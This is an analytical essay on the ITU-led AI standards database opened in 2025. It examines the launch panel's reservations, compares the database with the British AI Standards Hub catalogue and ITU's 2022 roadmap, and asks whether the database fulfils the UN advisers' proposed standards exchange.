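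ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, told the launch audience that the database would give policymakers and regulators a single, transparent and up-to-date point of access to AI standards. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said they need this because the number of standards often confuses governments, and some standards may overlap or be unfit for purpose. The database can show a regulator that two standards cover similar ground, but not which of them is unfit, because its records contain no assessments.

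The database is meant to help companies and developers find standards they can apply. ITU promises them "comprehensive standards suites", meaning sets of standards that work together. A company that makes a diagnostic app, for example, might need separate standards on data quality, risk management and medical software. The database could help it find all three, but none of the fields ITU lists connects a standard to others that belong with it, so the company would have to put the suite together itself.

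In a March 2025 speech, *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, ITU deputy secretary-general Tomas Lamanauskas called the planned database a repository for "trusted, responsible, ethical, international standards on AI". The database that opened four months later is less selective than that description suggested. It accepts entries from any standards body, and ITU does not describe a test of whether a standard is ethical or responsible. A company should therefore not treat a record as a recommendation.

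### The launch panel

Jamoussi asked six panellists whether a shared database would be useful. Five represented the UN or the standards bodies behind the project, and the sixth, Paul Gaskell, came from the British government, which supports a similar catalogue. Because these panellists were likely to approve of the database, their reservations are more informative than their approval.

Gill congratulated the organisers but said that the typical process for developing standards was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". He wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss their standards, learn from people who had applied them and reduce overlap. A database can support such meetings but does not speed up the work of committees.

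Asked about the database, Gill said he might not answer directly. He warned that "centralization will not help", since AI is a new field and nobody yet knows all the directions it will take. He was agreeing with an earlier call by Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, to involve more organisations, so he probably meant that standards work should not be left to too few of them, though the remark can sound like a criticism of a central database. The database centralises only information about standards, not the work of writing them.

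Metzger called the database "a very valuable step. But it's just that." He said that people would ultimately judge standards bodies by the real effects of their standards. The transcript attributes this answer to Gaskell, but the speaker is clearly Metzger, because Jamoussi calls on "Philippe" just before it and thanks him just after, and the speaker mentions sitting next to Paul.

IEEE's president, Kathleen Kramer, compared the goal to world peace, which everyone wants but nobody knows how to achieve. She cited an IEEE project on user-centred design that grew from 300 collaborators on its first draft to about 2,000. Working with that many people takes far more effort than adding finished work to a shared catalogue.

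Gaskell was the only panellist to offer evidence. He said that user feedback on the AI Standards Hub's catalogue showed that it had improved people's awareness and understanding of AI standards. He gave no figures and did not say how the hub had collected the feedback. It is reasonable to expect a similar catalogue to have a similar effect, but awareness is the easiest of the promised benefits to achieve. Users can learn that a standard exists without applying it, and standards bodies can know about each other's drafts and still continue developing both.

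ITU's report on the 2025 events mostly leaves out these reservations. It turns Gill's criticism into a general wish among panellists for "faster, more responsive standards development". Its summary of the panel omits his remark about centralisation and Metzger's description of the database as a stepping stone. The report therefore gives a more favourable impression of the discussion than the transcript supports.

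### Reactions outside the panel

IEEE welcomed the database on the day it opened. In its statement, Kramer said that including IEEE's standards would make them easier for policymakers, developers and regulators to find. IEEE correctly traced the idea to the UN advisers' report. Much of the statement promotes IEEE's own certification programme and ethics standards. Because it was issued on the first day, it could not include evidence that anyone had found the database useful.

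In the trade press, Hersey reported that the contributors considered the database only part of a solution for global AI governance. Price, a librarian who writes about research tools, repeated ITU's description without adding an opinion. Alexander Wilhelm, a doctoral student at Purdue University who attended the summit, wrote *AI for Good Summit 2025* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Wilhelm, 2025). He called the database "a step toward a more unified approach to standard setting" and liked its search filters, but did not report testing them.

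All of these notices date from the first month. Searches of the web, news sites and research preprints up to December 2026 turned up no independent evaluation, no usage figures and no policy document citing the database. The searches were limited and did not cover UN documents or the papers of ITU's governing Council, where a mention seems most likely. People may be using the database without writing about it, as they do with most catalogues.

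ITU's web page gives the number of publications but not the number of visitors or searches. ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025) says that the database "promises to enhance collaboration", which is still a prediction. A year after the launch, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on the next Geneva summit and discussed standards at length. Stokel-Walker covered a talk by Jamoussi and interviewed Metzger, but the article does not mention the database.

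Visitor numbers would show interest but little else. More convincing evidence would be a committee merging its project with a similar one it found in the database, or a regulator citing a standard that its staff discovered there. ITU could ask focal points to report such cases. NIST (2026) has published a possible approach to evaluating the impact of AI standards development, with examples, which standards bodies could build on if they wanted to take up Metzger's test.

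### Other ways to survey AI standards

The database was not the first of its kind. The AI Standards Hub's entry for the *Report of TWG AI* describes an earlier open-access database of AI specifications that representatives of many standards bodies and universities built together. The two most useful comparisons are the hub's own *Standards Database*, which three British institutions run, and ITU's 2022 AI standards roadmap.

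| | The database | AI Standards Hub | ITU's 2022 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | more than 870 publications | nearly 300 standards | chapters on 15 committees and organisations |
| Label for the human activity AI automates | yes | no | no |
| Filter by topic, such as bias | none described | yes | no |
| Filter for terminology or measurement standards | none described | yes | no |
| Space for comments | none described | yes | no |
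| Gap analysis | no | no | yes |

The database has almost three times as many entries as the British catalogue, although the totals are not strictly comparable because each organisation decides what to count. ITU's arrangement should keep records more current, since the standards bodies can update their own entries. In January 2026, the entries at the top of the British list were marked as last updated in January 2025.

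The British catalogue comes closer in one respect to the register that the UN's advisers proposed. Visitors can select standards that cover terminology, or those that set measurement requirements, which would help someone looking for a way to measure bias.

The British site also lets registered users discuss individual standards, as the advisers hoped the proposed exchange would. In January 2026 the entries at the top of its list had no replies or followers. Other entries may have attracted more interest, but a comment box is not enough to start a debate, because someone also has to invite the right people and give them a reason to respond.

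The database's seven contributors probably do not provide the "full picture of emerging AI standards" that Onoe wrote of in July 2026. Other catalogues cover three bodies that are not among the seven Onoe named. ITU's roadmap has chapters on W3C, which develops web standards, and the Khronos Group, which develops standards for graphics and computing hardware. The British catalogue includes work by CEN, a European standards body. A company that sells AI systems in Europe would have good reason to check CEN's work separately.

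ITU's 2022 roadmap is narrower in one respect, since ten of its fifteen chapters on standards work cover ITU's own groups. But it goes beyond listing standards and ends with an analysis of what was missing. A gap analysis dates quickly, and a database could supply fresh material for each new edition. ITU has not announced a gap analysis based on the database.

*Decoding AI Governance*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, shows another way to find gaps. Its map plots laws, declarations and standards against themes such as transparency. Where a theme has many laws but few technical standards, standards bodies may be able to help. The map is a draft and far from complete, while the database has many more standards but no comparable themes. Combining the two would be fairly easy if focal points labelled their records by theme. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented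 AI governance landscape* presented these tools in July 2026, a year after the database opened, as a way to bring coherence to a field that was still fragmenting.

### The three tasks of the proposed exchange

The database does part of the first task, the register, by listing standards from several organisations in one place. It does not include definitions or a label that separates evaluation standards from the rest.

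The database does not perform the second task, debate and evaluation. This matters for standards such as F.748.44, which ITU adopted in March 2025 for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. According to Stokel-Walker, its backers are turning it into a testing system, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and capable. A regulator can learn from a database record that F.748.44 exists, but would also want to know whether its benchmarks are good and who had a say in them. The advisers hoped people would discuss such questions at the proposed exchange.

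Several meetings have taken up parts of this debate. On the day of the launch, 100 leaders from governments, standards bodies and companies met for a round table in Geneva. ITU reports that participants wanted clearer definitions of AI terms across European and American laws, a request similar to the advisers' complaint about terminology. The round table discussed how standards in general could support regulation but did not review individual standards.

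The Seoul summit of December 2025 drew a wider group, including civil society and UN agencies. In the Seoul Statement, ISO, IEC and ITU made four commitments:

1. to take account of social as well as technical questions when they develop standards;
2. to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies standards;
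4. to work with governments and companies on training.

The first two respond to the advisers' criticism that standards bodies had neglected human rights, though "deepen the understanding" does not commit anyone to changing procedures. ISO announced the statement at 9 a.m. on the first day, so the three organisations must have agreed on the text before the summit's discussions began. Neither ISO's announcement nor ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* mentions the database or any plan to use the summit to evaluate standards.

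The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance is larger still. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants and followed 1,532 written submissions, according to the United Nations. The next is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is the separate policy dialogue that the advisers wanted alongside the exchange, and one of the forums Gill mentioned at the launch. ITU helps run its secretariat, which could make it easier to bring questions about standards there. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum whose results are summaries by the co-chairs, so it is unlikely to host a technical review of a benchmark.

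The third task, finding gaps, falls to people outside the database, who can use its records. ITU, ISO and IEC have done this for multimedia authenticity, which covers deepfakes and ways to verify where an image came from. Their collaboration on the subject published a map of existing standards in July 2025. In the United States, ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) announced a survey that identifies gaps across AI standards and is meant to show where new ones would most advance US leadership in AI. A global exchange might set different priorities, for example by giving more weight to countries that only import AI systems.

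Some standards bodies may go beyond all three tasks by writing AI specifications together. In autumn 2026 ETSI and TTA, both contributors to the database, signed a letter of intent with a Japanese standards body. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that they will study the benefits of an alliance modelled on 3GPP, the partnership that develops specifications for mobile networks. Joint specifications would prevent overlap more directly than a catalogue, which can only show where standards already overlap.

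### First step or substitute

There is a good case for starting with a catalogue, because people cannot compare standards or look for gaps until they know what exists. Onoe and Metzger both made versions of this argument at the launch, and the UN's advisers had also included a catalogue in their plan.

Politics is another reason to start by listing standards rather than evaluating them, although the standards bodies did not make this argument on the panel. An organisation can list a rival's standard without agreeing with it, but to evaluate one it must be willing to say publicly that the standard is weak or redundant, and to accept the same treatment in return. Stokel-Walker quotes Metzger as saying in 2026 that the world had become more fragmented and that "it's much more difficult to reach consensus". The founders had a working database within nine months, and two more standards bodies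 have since joined. If they had insisted on the whole exchange from the start, they might still be negotiating its rules.

A possible objection is that the standards bodies completed only the easy part of the exchange, the database, and gave it the name of the whole exchange. At the end of the launch panel, Jamoussi said the standards community had met the Compact's challenge by providing "an international AI standards exchange with concrete deliverables of a database". A government official who heard this could reasonably conclude that the exchange now existed and that nobody needed to build the forum. No critic appears to have made this argument about the database in print, but Gill's remarks support part of it, because he asked at the launch event for regular meetings to reduce overlap.

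Earlier catalogues also weaken the claim that the database was a first step. Britain already had a searchable catalogue, and ITU had completed a survey with a gap analysis three years before. The database improved on these in size and in the direct involvement of the standards bodies, but the harder work of comparing standards could have started with the material already available. Nearly seventeen months after the launch, the additions ITU has announced are mostly more records and contributors.

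If the catalogue is a first step, the standards bodies should eventually use it to publish something they could not easily have produced before, such as a list of overlapping drafts or a comparison of how their standards define "safety". The contributing organisations could produce such a list without a new treaty or UN office, but they would have to be willing to examine one another's work.
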